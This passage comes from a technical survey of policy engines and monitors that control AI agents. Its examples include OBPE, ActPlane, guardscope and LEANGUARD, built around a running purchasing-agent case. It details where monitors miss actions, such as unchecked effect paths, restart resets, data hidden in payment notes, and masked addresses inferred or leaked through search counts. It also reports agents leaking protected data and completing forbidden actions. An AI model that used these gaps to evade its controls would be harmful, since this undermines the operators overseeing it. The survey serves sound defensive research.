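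In their design, each policy j is a small function

π_j(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1],

where A is the agent's identity, P is the path (everything the agent has done so far on the task), s* is the proposed action, and Σ is a store of facts shared by all the organization's agents. The output is meant to be the probability that the action violates policy j. The functions must be deterministic, which rules out an LLM judge, but the agent's path can include a call to a judge as an ordinary step, and a policy can then read the result.

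Rereading the whole path before each action would be slow, so the engine keeps a state vector for each task, which is a short list of running values such as the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has read, whether a human has given approval, and how many steps the agent has taken. The engine updates the vector after every step, and the policies read from it. Engineers can therefore test a policy alone by giving it an invented state vector and checking the score. Policies that don't depend on one another can run in parallel, and those that need only the agent's identity can run once, before the task starts.

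The engine combines the scores as

v = 1 − Π(1 − π_j).

Each factor 1 − π_j is the probability that the action complies with policy j. Multiplying the factors gives the probability that it complies with every policy, and subtracting that from 1 gives v, the probability that it violates at least one. For scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, so v = 0.352. The engine compares v with thresholds the organization sets and lets the action pass, pauses it (for example, to ask a human) or blocks it.

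Multiplying the factors is correct only if the violations are independent. Suppose all three scores reflect the same uncertainty about whether an attachment is confidential, and any action that violates either of the 0.1 policies also violates the 0.2 policy. The probability of at least one violation is then 0.2. If no action could violate two of the policies at once, the probabilities would add up to 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, the action would pass in the first case but not in the second, even though the three scores are the same. Overlap seems likely because the policies read the same state vector.

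The combined score also rises as an organization adds policies. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give v = 0.65, assuming independence. Kaptein and colleagues write that v "does not grow artificially" with the number of policies, which is true in the sense that it never exceeds 1. But they list as an open problem that many low scores together could block an action that no single policy would block. They recommend that an organization do a dry run of each new policy and test it on a representative sample of past runs before enforcing it.

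Another difficulty is that the scores are not yet probabilities. One of the example policies scores any attempt to send data outside the organization by dividing the highest sensitivity level the agent has read by the maximum level. If the agent has read a level 3 file on a 5-point scale, an email it sends outside the organization gets 0.6, but nobody has shown that 60% of such emails leak something. Another policy's score rises steadily with the number of steps and reaches 1 at a set maximum. If that maximum is 100 steps, the same email at step 30 gets 0.3 from this policy, and the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72. With a blocking threshold of 0.7, the engine would allow the email early in a task and block it later, only because the agent had taken more steps. Kyvvu treats the scores in its implementation as indicators of severity because it doesn't yet have the labeled data to calibrate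 them.

These problems affect fewer decisions than the formula might suggest, because Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to return only 0 or 1. A score of 1 makes one factor zero, so v = 1 whatever the other scores are and the action is vetoed. When every policy returns only 0 or 1, the formula is the same as deny-overrides except in its default. If no policy reacts to an action, v = 0 and the action passes, so the organization needs a further policy that returns 1 for any type of action not on the agent's permitted list.

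*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower role for scores. An action must first pass every hard check, such as those on identity, tools, data and budget. A risk score may then exclude some of the remaining actions or rank them, but a low risk score can't permit an action that failed a hard check. This seems the better arrangement for the purchasing company, because a purchase is either within the $250 limit or not, and a low risk score for everything else about it is no reason to exceed the limit.

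### Combining restrictions that only narrow

Evaluators can do more than allow or deny. They can also change a request or remove parts of a response, and two changes are harder to combine than two verdicts. Millstone and colleagues address this in their design, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). "Out-of-band" means that enforcement happens outside the agent's reasoning. OBPE has three stages:

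- **The gate** denies, holds or permits the call. Every call starts out denied, and only a rule written by the data owner can make it eligible.
- **Request shaping** can add conditions to a database query, limit the number of records, or change the values that the agent wants to write.
- **Response shaping** removes records, then fields, then sensitive text within the remaining fields.

Suppose the purchasing agent requests a list of invoices. Finance owns the invoice data and sets the maximum access allowed, and the team that built the agent adds its own restrictions.

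| Part of the exchange | Finance's rules | Builder's rules | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Permit | No restriction | Permit |
| Query | All invoices | Office supplies only | Office supplies only |
| Record limit | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Fields returned | Supplier, amount, due date | Supplier, amount, internal notes | Supplier, amount |

The builder listed the internal notes, but the agent doesn't receive them because finance never granted them.

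Each combined result is a meet, or greatest lower bound. Millstone and colleagues order restrictions so that x ≤ y if y admits everything x admits. The meet of two restrictions is then the loosest one that respects both. For record limits, the meet is the smaller number; for lists of fields, the fields that appear on both lists; and for queries, the requirement that both conditions hold. For the gate, it is the stricter outcome, with deny below hold and hold below permit.

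The meet of a set of restrictions is the same in any order and however often a restriction is repeated, so the order in which the software finds the matching rules doesn't matter. If M is the combined restriction so far, adding a restriction r produces the meet of M and r, which by definition is never looser than M. Adding a restriction therefore never gives the agent more permission, so the builder's rules can never take it above finance's ceiling.

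These guarantees don't cover a new permit rule, because it extends the agent's authority. They also cover only what the agent may receive, not which records it actually gets. If the builder narrows the list to office supplies, the first 100 results may include invoices that would have been on a later page of the full list. The agent was already entitled to those invoices but might not have seen them without the restriction.

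The proofs rest on five conditions:

1. The platform attaches the agent's identity outside the tool call's arguments, and every request and response goes through the boundary.
2. The boundary denies any call that no owner rule permits, and the policies being compared are otherwise fixed.
3. Each stage has a stable meaning. In particular, adding a condition to a query must return only records that meet both the old and the new conditions.
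4. The boundary removes a field from a write only if leaving it out keeps the stored value unchanged, and it adjusts a number only in the direction that the system's description marks as restrictive.
5. Stored facts stay fixed during each decision, and a held call sends nothing to the outside system. An approval later releases only the exact request that the approver saw.

The third condition is easy to break. Suppose the agent searches for "supplier A or supplier B" and the boundary appends "and office supplies". Many query languages apply "and" before "or", so the search would return everything from supplier A plus the office supplies from supplier B. The boundary has to put the agent's query in parentheses before adding its own condition, or deny the call if it can't. The fourth condition matters because a lower number isn't always safer. Reducing a payment from $120 to $100 restricts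 the action, but reducing the approvals a payment needs from two to one does not.

Text rewriting doesn't fit the ordering. Suppose one rule replaces email addresses with "[EMAIL]" and another replaces a secret client's domain with "[CLIENT]". If the email rule runs first on "bob@acme.com", the agent receives "[EMAIL]". If the client rule runs first, the text becomes "bob@[CLIENT]", which the email rule no longer recognizes as an address, so "bob" stays visible. The result depends on which rule runs first, and adding the client rule can reveal a name that the email rule alone would have hidden.

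Even if the order is fixed, two rewrites may reveal different parts of a value, such as the first four digits of an account number and the last four, and neither result is a narrower version of the other. OBPE therefore puts its rewriting rules in a fixed order, gives full removal of a value precedence over partial masking, and uses replacement text that can't trigger another rule. These choices make the outcome repeatable, but they don't show that the rules find every secret or that adding a rule never reveals more. Millstone and colleagues claim that a value is absent from the response only if OBPE removes the whole field or fully redacts the value.

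Tripathi and colleagues, who work for Volkswagen Digital Services and Scania, apply similar mathematics to an agent's whole set of permissions. When two policies combine, the agent gets the stricter security profile, only the tools and data that both policies permit, and the smaller budget. Human approval is required if either policy requires it, and the agent must meet both policies' duties to record evidence. The platform, the team, the user, the agent's configuration and the approval under which it was published can each tighten the profile but not loosen it. The same rules apply when one agent delegates work to another. They prove that the combined policy is the least restrictive one that is at least as strict as both originals.

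Those proofs assume the system has the right facts. In the paper's evaluation, the runtime intervened on 94.8% of the events that violated policy. Tripathi and colleagues link the remaining failures to wrong or missing facts, such as a misclassified document or an outdated description of a service.

### When a change follows a check

Order matters again when one component checks a value and another changes it afterward. Suppose purchases above $100 need approval, and the amount check passes a $95 order. A shipping component then adds a $12 delivery charge, and the payment service receives a request for $107. Both components worked correctly, but the company has made a purchase above $100 without approval.

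The simplest remedy is to make all changes first and then run every check on the exact request that will go out. If a later component has to change the request, the checks can run again. OBPE instead decides first and allows later stages only to narrow what the gate approved. For example, a payment acceptable at $95 would normally be acceptable at $80.

That reasoning fails for checks that compare exact values. For example, a Sapien policy can require the payment to match the total on a quote. If the quote is for $95 and a later component reduces the payment to $80, the request fails the check even though the payment is smaller. OBPE's conditions exclude one such case by not letting a query condition depend on a written value that request shaping changes. Its rule on approvals has the same purpose, since a manager's approval of a $95 order doesn't cover later changes to that order.

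### What happened when Redpanda tested OBPE

Millstone and colleagues at Redpanda tested the company's own system on mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow. They used a simplified version of OBPE and four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. They ran each of 71 tasks three times in each of 17 combinations of model and configuration, for a total of 3,621 trials.

In the main comparison, all agents had six data-handling rules in their prompt, and some also had OBPE. Another set of agents had neither the rules nor OBPE. A "trace failure" in the table means at least one event in the next three rows occurred. "Safe-useful" means the agent did the permitted work, with the expected tool calls, without a trace failure or any other disclosure that an LLM judge could find.

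| Outcome | Neither | Prompt rules | Prompt rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden action completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe-useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt rules led the agents to reveal much less protected data in their final answers but barely reduced how often that data reached the model, whereas OBPE blocked the data before the model received it.

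The table weights each trial equally, although some scenarios have a dozen tasks and most have only one. Millstone and colleagues also compared the same tasks with and without OBPE, weighting each scenario equally. Trace failures were 41.2 percentage points lower with OBPE (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). Safe-useful completion was 21.8 points higher (9.5 to 35.2), or 19.1 points higher according to a second LLM judge. No humans checked the judges, which agreed on 87.2% of verdicts about whether a task was fulfilled.

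The fall in fulfilled tasks from 79.1% to 60.9% is partly due to the choice of tasks. Of the 71 tasks, OBPE was supposed to deny ten and hold two for a human, and an agent can't fulfill a task if its request is denied or held. With OBPE, the fulfillment rate was 71.7% on the 54 tasks that called for a narrowed request or response, and 90.0% on the five that OBPE was supposed to pass unchanged. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work.

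An experiment with Claude Sonnet is more informative about composition, because it added the protections one layer at a time.

| Protections | Trials without a trace failure | Tasks fulfilled | Safe-useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on calls and records | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| Plus removal of fields | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| Plus masking of fields and limits on writes | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
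| Plus masking of patterns in text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

Each layer caught failures that the earlier ones missed. For instance, record controls could keep a whole record from the agent, but they couldn't hide a confidential note inside a record the agent was allowed to read. Pattern masking caught passwords and similar credentials in ordinary text. The last figure of 100% applies only to these tasks, because pattern masking has the weakest guarantee of any part of OBPE.

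For comparison, Millstone and colleagues replaced OBPE with an LLM that reviewed each of the agent's messages after the tools had run. With this reviewer, 58.6% of Sonnet's trials still had a trace failure, compared with none under OBPE. The reviewer could withhold an answer, but by then the protected data had reached the model and any forbidden action had already taken effect. The reviewer also required 930 additional model calls, while OBPE required none.

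The tests also exposed a failure of the third condition. In 116 trials of the main comparison, the mock systems mishandled a query after OBPE had added its conditions to the agent's own, and in 65 of those trials the resulting filter was too broad. Leaving out all 116 trials changed the estimated reduction in trace failures only slightly, from 41.2 to 40.5 points. The fault was in the mock systems rather than in OBPE's rules, which shows that the guarantee depends on software the policy's author may not control.

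The released version of OBPE can hold a call for approval, but it can't resume the call once someone approves it. It also can't enforce a limit on a running total, such as the purchasing company's $250 daily limit. Redpanda's commercial version has both features, according to the paper, but the evaluation didn't test that version.

Two kinds of disclosure got past OBPE. In four of the 1,065 trials with full OBPE, the agent's final answer contained a protected email address that the agent had never received. It had worked out the address from a person's name and the domain's usual address format. In another trial, the agent searched on an email field that OBPE had masked and reported that two records matched "@partner", one matched "yara" and one matched "singh". The response hid the addresses, but the mock system had used the real ones to count the matches, so each count revealed something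 about them. OBPE had permitted all these searches. Rounding the counts or limiting the number of such searches might prevent this leak, but Millstone and colleagues tested neither defense.

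## Does every action reach the check?

The first of OBPE's five conditions is that every request and response goes through the boundary. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) calls this principle complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." It corresponds to Anderson's requirement that the monitor is always invoked.

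The principle covers startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. Suppose the purchasing agent's harness crashes with two payments waiting and resends them when it restarts. If it sends them straight to the payment service, even a well-written rule on approved suppliers has no effect, because the engine never evaluates it. Failing closed doesn't help either, because no check has produced an error. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and they were skeptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

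A policy engine's rules can't ensure that every action is checked, a property called complete mediation. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which presents a gate for agent frameworks, acknowledges that its guarantee holds only if every effect goes to the gate first, and that this depends on how engineers deploy the gate, not on a proof.

### What a check can observe from each position

| Position | What the check can read | What reaches it |
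|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's software | Tool name, arguments, sometimes the session so far | Actions that the harness handles as tool calls |
| Gateway in front of the tools | The content of each request and the details sent with it | Requests that the deployment routes through the gateway |
| Operating system | File paths, network addresses, which program started which | Most operations on files, networks and other programs |

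For the $90 toner payment, a check inside the harness can read the amount, the account number and the user's request for toner. A gateway can read the amount and the account number if the payment tool sits behind it. A monitor in the operating system typically intercepts system calls, the requests that programs make to the system's core (the kernel) to open a file, start a program or use the network. It can detect that a program connected to the payment service, but it can't enforce the $100 limit because it doesn't have the amount.

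A monitor in the operating system is better placed to check the fourth condition. It can record which programs open a confidential file and which of them later connect to an outside address, even if neither event appears in a tool call. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) points out that a tool can do more than its description says, and that a check of only the call and its output may not reveal the extra behavior.

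A monitor in this position has less information about what an action is for. *Kairos*, which checks whatever enters and leaves the agent's virtual machine, also decrypts web requests, so it has more information than a system-call monitor. But when it refused every effect that its fixed policy couldn't clear, agents completed only 42.7% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo. When it held the uncertain effects and let an LLM judge compare them with the user's task, agents completed 85.1%, about as many as without any defense. Attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time with the judge, compared with 47.0% without a defense, and the strict version was no safer. These are the designers' own results, but they suggest that a monitor at this level needs information about the task as well as the operation.

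Joos and Pradel supply that context directly. Before a tool runs, their system receives the user's task, the tool's description and the agent's reason for calling it. An LLM judge then uses this information to decide whether to allow unfamiliar system calls. In their tests with coding agents, the success rate of 340 attacks fell from 99.41% to 10.59%, and an ordinary task took 47 seconds longer. To call the judge less often, the system reuses the judge's decisions on repeated accesses for the rest of the run. This kind of shortcut worried Saltzer and Schroeder, because an access that suits one step of a task may not suit a later one.

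### How ActPlane carries policy into the kernel

*ActPlane* began with a study of the rules people give to coding agents. Its designers collected 64 popular software projects that include written instructions for agents, then used language models to split the instructions into 2,116 statements and label them. Human reviewers checked a sample of 100. About 64% of the statements were policies, meaning they required, forbade or set a condition on an action. The designers then sorted these 1,361 policies by what a check would need to observe.

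| What the check must observe | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning, communication or style | 17% |
| The contents of files | 38% |
| One event, such as a command or a network connection | 29% |
| Several events, in order or linked by a flow of data | 16% |

*ActPlane* can enforce the last two kinds of policy, which make up 45% of the total. So even if every operation reached the kernel monitor, more than half of these policies would need some other check.

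Many policies also leave out information needed to enforce them. "Run the full test suite before committing" doesn't specify the test command. Among the policies that software could observe, 73.6% depended on knowledge of the project or the current task. *ActPlane* therefore has an agent read the instruction and the project, then write a rule that specifies actual commands, files or addresses. A compiler turns the rule into a compact table, and small programs inside the kernel check the table when a process starts another program, opens a file or makes a connection.

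To support rules that depend on several events, *ActPlane* attaches labels to processes, files and network endpoints. If the purchasing company labeled its confidential price list, any program that read the list would acquire the label, and so would any file the program then wrote. A rule could refuse outside connections to every program with that label. FORGE passes labels along similarly, but through the model's messages instead of programs' reads and writes. As in FORGE, ActPlane's labels can spread to a lot of harmless work, because they normally stay on once attached.

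A rule can block an operation, end the program responsible or merely notify the agent. Only blocking happens before the operation. Ending the program happens just afterward, which may be early enough to stop a program that has barely started but is too late to save a file it has already deleted. Joos and Pradel observed such a deletion with a different monitor, which correctly flagged it but killed the process after the file was gone.

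*ActPlane* tests its system on 190 recorded coding sessions based on 38 of the policies. The system detected 77.2% of the violations, while three checks at the level of prompts or tool calls detected 34–40%. All of them did about equally well on direct violations, and the gap came mainly from indirect ones, in which the tool call looks harmless and the forbidden effect occurs at a lower level. Two of the three kinds of violation in the test were indirect by design, so the overall figures don't indicate how much the system would add in ordinary use. It also raised false alarms in 18 of the 76 sessions that complied with the rules, nearly always because a rule was too broad.

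The test is also relevant to how much a denial should tell the agent. When *ActPlane* gave no explanation, it still detected 75.4% of violations, but the agent then complied after only 31.4% of those detections. With an explanation, the agent complied after 97.7%, although the test had no attacker who might exploit the explanation.

A second test used OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks in which the agent is asked to do something unsafe, such as tampering with financial records. Before each task, a language model wrote a policy from the task description. It found nothing concrete to forbid in 58 tasks. Without *ActPlane*, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. *ActPlane* stopped 78 of these (74%). Its rules also triggered on 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

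The benchmark suits this method unusually well because the task description often names the dangerous action, whereas a prompt injection arrives later, in material the policy writer hasn't read. Some of the 28 failures involved harmful messages or file contents, which *ActPlane* isn't designed to judge. In others, the policy writer had produced a suitable rule, but the effect took place inside a separate service, so the action never reached a point where *ActPlane* could apply the rule.

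With 32 rules, the slowdown was only 1.9% for a replay of an agent's work and 6.5% for compiling the Linux kernel, a much heavier load.

### How much each position covers

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured coverage separately from decision quality. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's action can reach its effect, in nine families including tool calls, network connections, delegation to other agents and work that runs later. They worked out what happens on each path under eight deployment designs. A path counts as checked if it crosses an enforcement point, and as blocked if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, closes it. In the table, "depends" means the outcome varies with how engineers connect the parts.

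| Design | Checked | Blocked | Depends | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tools also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness checks plus a gateway for remote tools | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
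| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five of the 15 paths go unchecked in every design except the last. Gateways have the narrowest coverage, but they were the largest group among the existing products and research systems that Toyoda and colleagues classified. The researchers placed FORGE, based on its documentation, among the engines that run inside the agent's process.

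These numbers are shares of the listed paths and don't measure how often agents use each one. An agent that only calls remote tools through a gateway might never use 14 of the 15 paths. The list may also be incomplete, since Toyoda and colleagues compiled it from the agents they examined, in discussion with two AI models.

To test the table, they ran the same 15 scripted actions under each design while a separate sensor recorded what happened in the kernel. No language model was involved, so every run was the same. One harness, Pi, ran under all eight designs, and a second, OpenClaw, produced identical counts with a gateway for remote tools. The controls included the enforcement module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source gateway called agentgateway, Pi's own checks, and *ActPlane* for the kernel. Unlike most of the evaluations described so far, this one mainly tested products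 built by others.

With checks in the harness, all seven tool calls were checked and the other eight actions took effect unchecked. *ActPlane* also checked seven of the 15 actions, far below the share that the table gives for the kernel. It missed all seven tool calls and one network action, because a kernel monitor checks only the types of operation that its developers have attached a check to. *ActPlane* loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

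The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table is based on analysis. "Checked" means only that an action reached an enforcement point, where a badly written policy could still allow it.

### What follows for one engine and for several evaluators

A single engine at one point applies every rule to the same description of each action. It also misses anything that isn't visible from that point, however good the rules are. The company can close the routes that bypass the engine. *Stop Means Stop* does this by having the kernel block all of a tool's network connections except the one to the gate. The purchasing agent needs only a catalog, some files, email and a way to pay invoices, so the company could put all of these behind a gateway and remove everything else without hindering its work much. A coding agent has to run programs that nobody listed in advance, so closing every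 unchecked route would stop much of its work.

Placing evaluators at several points above the kernel can cover more paths than a single design does. In Toyoda and colleagues' table, harness checks leave nine paths unchecked and the most extensive gateway leaves seven. Together they would leave only the five that every design above the kernel misses, if engineers connected the parts so that the "depends" cases were covered. Toyoda and colleagues' conclusion that such combinations give the checks more information about each action but no additional coverage is therefore right for those five paths but too strong in general. Adding checks in the kernel helps more. The harness checks and *ActPlane* each covered a different seven of the 15 test actions, so a combination should cover 14. Toyoda and colleagues recommend pairing these two layers but didn't test the pair.

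Before combining the evaluators' verdicts, the system then has to establish that they concern the same action. An evaluator in the harness receives "pay $90 to account 4471", while one in the kernel detects a program connecting to an address. The kernel's record doesn't identify the tool call, so Toyoda and colleagues had to match it with other records. Joos and Pradel avoid some of this matching by notifying their monitor whenever a tool starts and finishes.

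*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes how the agreement can break down. Each control may be reasonable alone, but one can drop or reinterpret a fact that the next relies on. If a gateway approves a payment to a supplier's short name and another component turns the name into an account number, the last check needs evidence that this is the account the gateway approved. Zheng and Yang, who founded a security company, also argue that mediation must cover a whole class of effects rather than one tool. For the fourth condition, that class is every way of sending data outside, not just email.

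The verdicts also arrive at different times, the harness evaluator's before the tool runs and the kernel evaluator's while it is running, so the combining rule can't wait for both. If an action never reaches one of the evaluators, that evaluator returns no verdict. Under deny-overrides, a missing verdict has the same effect as "not applicable" unless the combining rule specifies which evaluators should return one.

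*ZeroGate* (2026) recommends excluding uncovered routes from any coverage claim and labeling the components that only observe. It also suggests testing either design by stopping the gate and confirming that the protected operations can no longer go through.

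## Which safety invariants can the checks be shown to uphold?

To show that the purchasing company's checks keep spending within $250 a day, engineers must show that no run of permitted actions can take a day's spending past $250. This must hold for runs of any length, including ones nobody has thought of. The daily-total evaluator's specification is to deny any payment that would take its running total above $250. Showing that the evaluator meets this specification is a much weaker result, because the company could still overspend, for example if some purchases never enter the total.

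Under deny-overrides, an action goes ahead only if no evaluator denies it. If each evaluator meets its specification, every permitted action satisfies all the specifications. To prove that the invariant holds throughout a run of any length, the engineers then have to show that it holds at the start and that every permitted action preserves it.

For the daily limit, the total s starts at zero. The evaluator permits a payment of x dollars only if s + x ≤ 250, and s + x becomes the new total, so the total never exceeds 250. This proof about s applies to the company's actual spending only if every purchase adds its full price to s and nothing else changes s during the day.

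### Coverage of the four conditions

Suppose the company's evaluators have two weaknesses. The data evaluator checks emails but not payments, although each payment carries a short note to the supplier. The daily-total evaluator keeps its total in memory, so restarting the program resets it to zero. In the table, "rule" means the evaluator has a rule for the condition, and "state" means it has the stored facts needed to judge the condition.

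| Condition | Amount evaluator | Daily-total evaluator | Supplier evaluator | Data evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval above $100 | Rule: yes. State: yes | Rule: no. State: no | Rule: no. State: no | Rule: no. State: no |
| At most $250 a day | Rule: no. State: no | Rule: yes. State: only until a restart | Rule: no. State: no | Rule: no. State: no |
| Approved suppliers only | Rule: no. State: no | Rule: no. State: no | Rule: yes. State: yes | Rule: no. State: no |
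| No confidential data sent outside | Rule: no. State: no | Rule: no. State: no | Rule: no. State: no | Rule: for email only. State: yes |

Two of the conditions can fail even if all four evaluators pass their own tests. First, the agent can copy a line from the confidential price list into the note on a $90 payment. The supplier evaluator receives that payment, but it has no rule about notes and no labels showing which files are confidential. The data evaluator has the labels but doesn't check payments. Closing this gap requires a new rule. Second, the rule for the daily limit is correct, but the agent can spend another $250 after a restart at noon unless the evaluator saves its total to disk.

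Each condition also depends on a single evaluator. A single engine would merge the four columns into one, so a rule about payment notes could use the labels right away, but the engine could still have the same gap if nobody thought of that rule.

### What tests establish

A unit test runs one evaluator on a chosen input and compares the verdict with the expected one. For the daily limit, engineers might set the total to $180 and confirm that the evaluator allows a $70 payment and denies one of $71. Such tests catch ordinary mistakes, such as writing "less than" instead of "at most". They wouldn't reveal the restart problem, because each test sets the total itself. They also can't reveal that a new tool never calls the evaluator.

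Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes this last problem in a demonstration agent for bank support staff. The agent needed verified authorization before reading or changing the data of any customer or other entity in a sensitive risk tier, such as "vip" or "high_net_worth". It had a gate for deposit accounts that ran on the server, followed fixed rules and had its own tests. The gate covered new VIP deposit accounts automatically. But the services for loans, brokerage and client records, which shipped later, never called the gate.

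Microsoft found the gap with ASSERT, its open-source tool that generates test conversations from a written requirement, runs them against the live agent, and records every tool call. The requirement didn't mention deposit accounts, so ASSERT generated requests about all four types of record, with varying amounts of pressure from the user. The tool calls showed which services returned data without an authorization check. A developer who wrote tests by reading the gate's code would have had little reason to test requests for loan records.

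To close the gap, Microsoft used Agent Control Specification (ACS), its companion project for enforcing policies. One rule, written in Rego, checks the risk tier instead of the type of record. For reads, the rule runs after the tool returns, because the risk tier is part of the record. On 72 fixed test prompts, the rate of unauthorized access fell from 8% to 0%, while a warning in the agent's prompt reduced it only to 6%. No version interfered with legitimate requests. The test is small, and Microsoft made the tools, the agent and the test cases.

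A similar gap could open again. Microsoft's published rule treats a record without a risk tier as "standard" and applies only to tools on a list of read tools. If the bank adds a mortgage service whose records lack a risk tier, or leaves its tool off the list, the rule won't stop the agent from reading a VIP's mortgage. Denying access when the risk tier is missing would at least make the rule fail closed.

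Some requirements can't be checked by testing a structured field. The same agent also gave in to users who claimed an authority they hadn't proved, and the structured fields of their requests looked just like those of legitimate ones. Microsoft used a classifier for these requests. On 120 new test cases, the classifier and a stricter prompt each eliminated the violations. The agent mishandled 27% of legitimate requests with the classifier, the same as with no new control, and 47% with the stricter prompt. Tests like these can estimate how often a classifier fails, but a proof requires a condition that software can evaluate exactly.

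### From policy text to checked code

Companies usually write their policies in prose, so somebody has to translate them before any proof can start. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write a policy function in Python along with the conditions that the function must satisfy. The system asks the user about ambiguities and runs automatically generated unit tests. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove a statement of the form

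{P} f {Q},

which means that if P is true before the function f runs, Q is true when it finishes. For the supplier condition, P could be that the list of approved accounts has loaded, and Q that f returns "allow" only for an account on the list. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises its work.

The proof covers one call to one function, so it doesn't establish a limit on the total of a series of payments. A language model also extracts the function's arguments from the agent's text at run time. If the model misreads an account number, the function gives a correct answer about the wrong account. The published tests also don't show how much the proof contributes. When Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time, the average attack success rate fell from 53.5% to 0% before they added formal verification.

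*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses simpler checks and no theorem prover. A language model turns each clause of a policy into candidate rules. Each rule names the tools it guards and a condition, chosen from a fixed list, that either forbids the call or must hold before it. Ordinary software then compares each candidate with the tools' published descriptions. It repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidates from an airline's policy (37%) and 7 of 53 from a retailer's (13%) because of structural defects. One retail candidate required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past that point.

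That defect would not have violated any safety invariant. A gate that denies everything upholds all four of the purchasing company's conditions, so engineers also need evidence that the agent can still do its job. NOMOS checks for deadlocks in one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that block each other. For example, one rule might require a supplier to be registered before the agent can request approval, while another requires approval before the agent can register the supplier.

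Yu and colleagues at the firm Corners tested their gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. They counted violations among the calls that changed something, using a separate, handwritten set of rules. With the gate, the rate fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. They traced all but one of the 43 remaining violations to gaps in coverage, where the compiler had not turned a clause into a rule or had not attached the rule to every tool that needed it. For instance, the retail rule on customer confirmation didn't cover the tool that changes a customer's address. The company's unchecked payment notes are the same kind of gap.

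### Proving that the engine follows its policy

The LEANGUARD monitor by Sankar and colleagues is a single engine with a machine-checked proof. Its decision depends on a context c, which contains the proposed call, facts that trusted software reads from the company's systems, and the history of earlier events. If p stands for the permits that apply, r for the requirements and f for the forbid rules, then

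allow ⇔ ⋁ p(c) ∧ ⋀ r(c) ∧ ⋀ ¬f(c) ∧ ErrorFree(c).

A call is allowed only if at least one rule permits it, it complies with every other rule, and it causes no error. Rules can refer to the past through three operators: one for the previous relevant event, one for something that happened at least once, and one for a condition that has held ever since some event. For example, the purchasing company could require that a manager has approved this particular order at some point.

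Sankar and colleagues defined the rules separately in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and then proved in Lean that whenever the engine returns "allow", the context satisfies the formula under that definition. A programming mistake in how the engine evaluates "ever since" would have made the proof fail. The agent therefore can't take an action the policy denies, as long as the observed facts are accurate and every consequential call passes through the monitor.

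The theorem holds for every policy, including one that permits all payments and has no rule about suppliers. It therefore shows that the engine meets its specification, but not that the company's invariants hold. Sankar and colleagues also prove a result about one policy template, which they use on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Under this template, every admitted call uses a reviewed tool and has authorization for each of its effects. A call that needs approval must also have a confirmation that no earlier call has used. This confirmation requirement is close to the company's condition on purchases above $100.

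Agents based on each of five Qwen models attempted 278 tasks from τ²-bench. Without the monitor, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, and with it they executed none. This zero is guaranteed by design, because the monitor lets through only calls that the policy permits, and violations are counted using the same policy. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the monitor, 68.9% when it denied calls without explanation, and 70.9% when it told them which rule they had broken. The difference between 72.7% and 70.9% was not statistically significant.

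Comparing the runs with the benchmark's full written policy is more informative. An LLM judge flagged 9.7% of runs without the monitor and 6.5% with the monitor and explanations. In the 88 runs flagged with the monitor and explanations, Sankar and colleagues found mistakes by the judge and requirements that the Lean policy left out. In some cases, the model simulating the customer's confirmation screen had recorded a confirmation incorrectly.

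DTap showed another limit of coverage. The agents under LEANGUARD had permission only to read data, but 289 attacks succeeded because the harm was in what the agents told the user, such as a false bill amount, which no rule about tool calls covers.

Lean can also search for a permitted alternative to a denied call. If an agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and proposes to spend 70, the search can return 40 with a proof that the policy permits it. Sankar and colleagues applied the search to 252 recorded denials caused by the values in a call and found a permitted change for 88 of them. The agents never received these suggestions. Somebody also has to specify which changes preserve the user's purpose. For example, with $180 already spent, cutting a $90 payment to $70 would satisfy the daily limit but leave the supplier $20 short.

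### Tether and proofs about whole runs

Tether, a monitor for command-line agents (Sistla et al.), lets a user state an invariant and prove that a policy upholds it in runs of any length.

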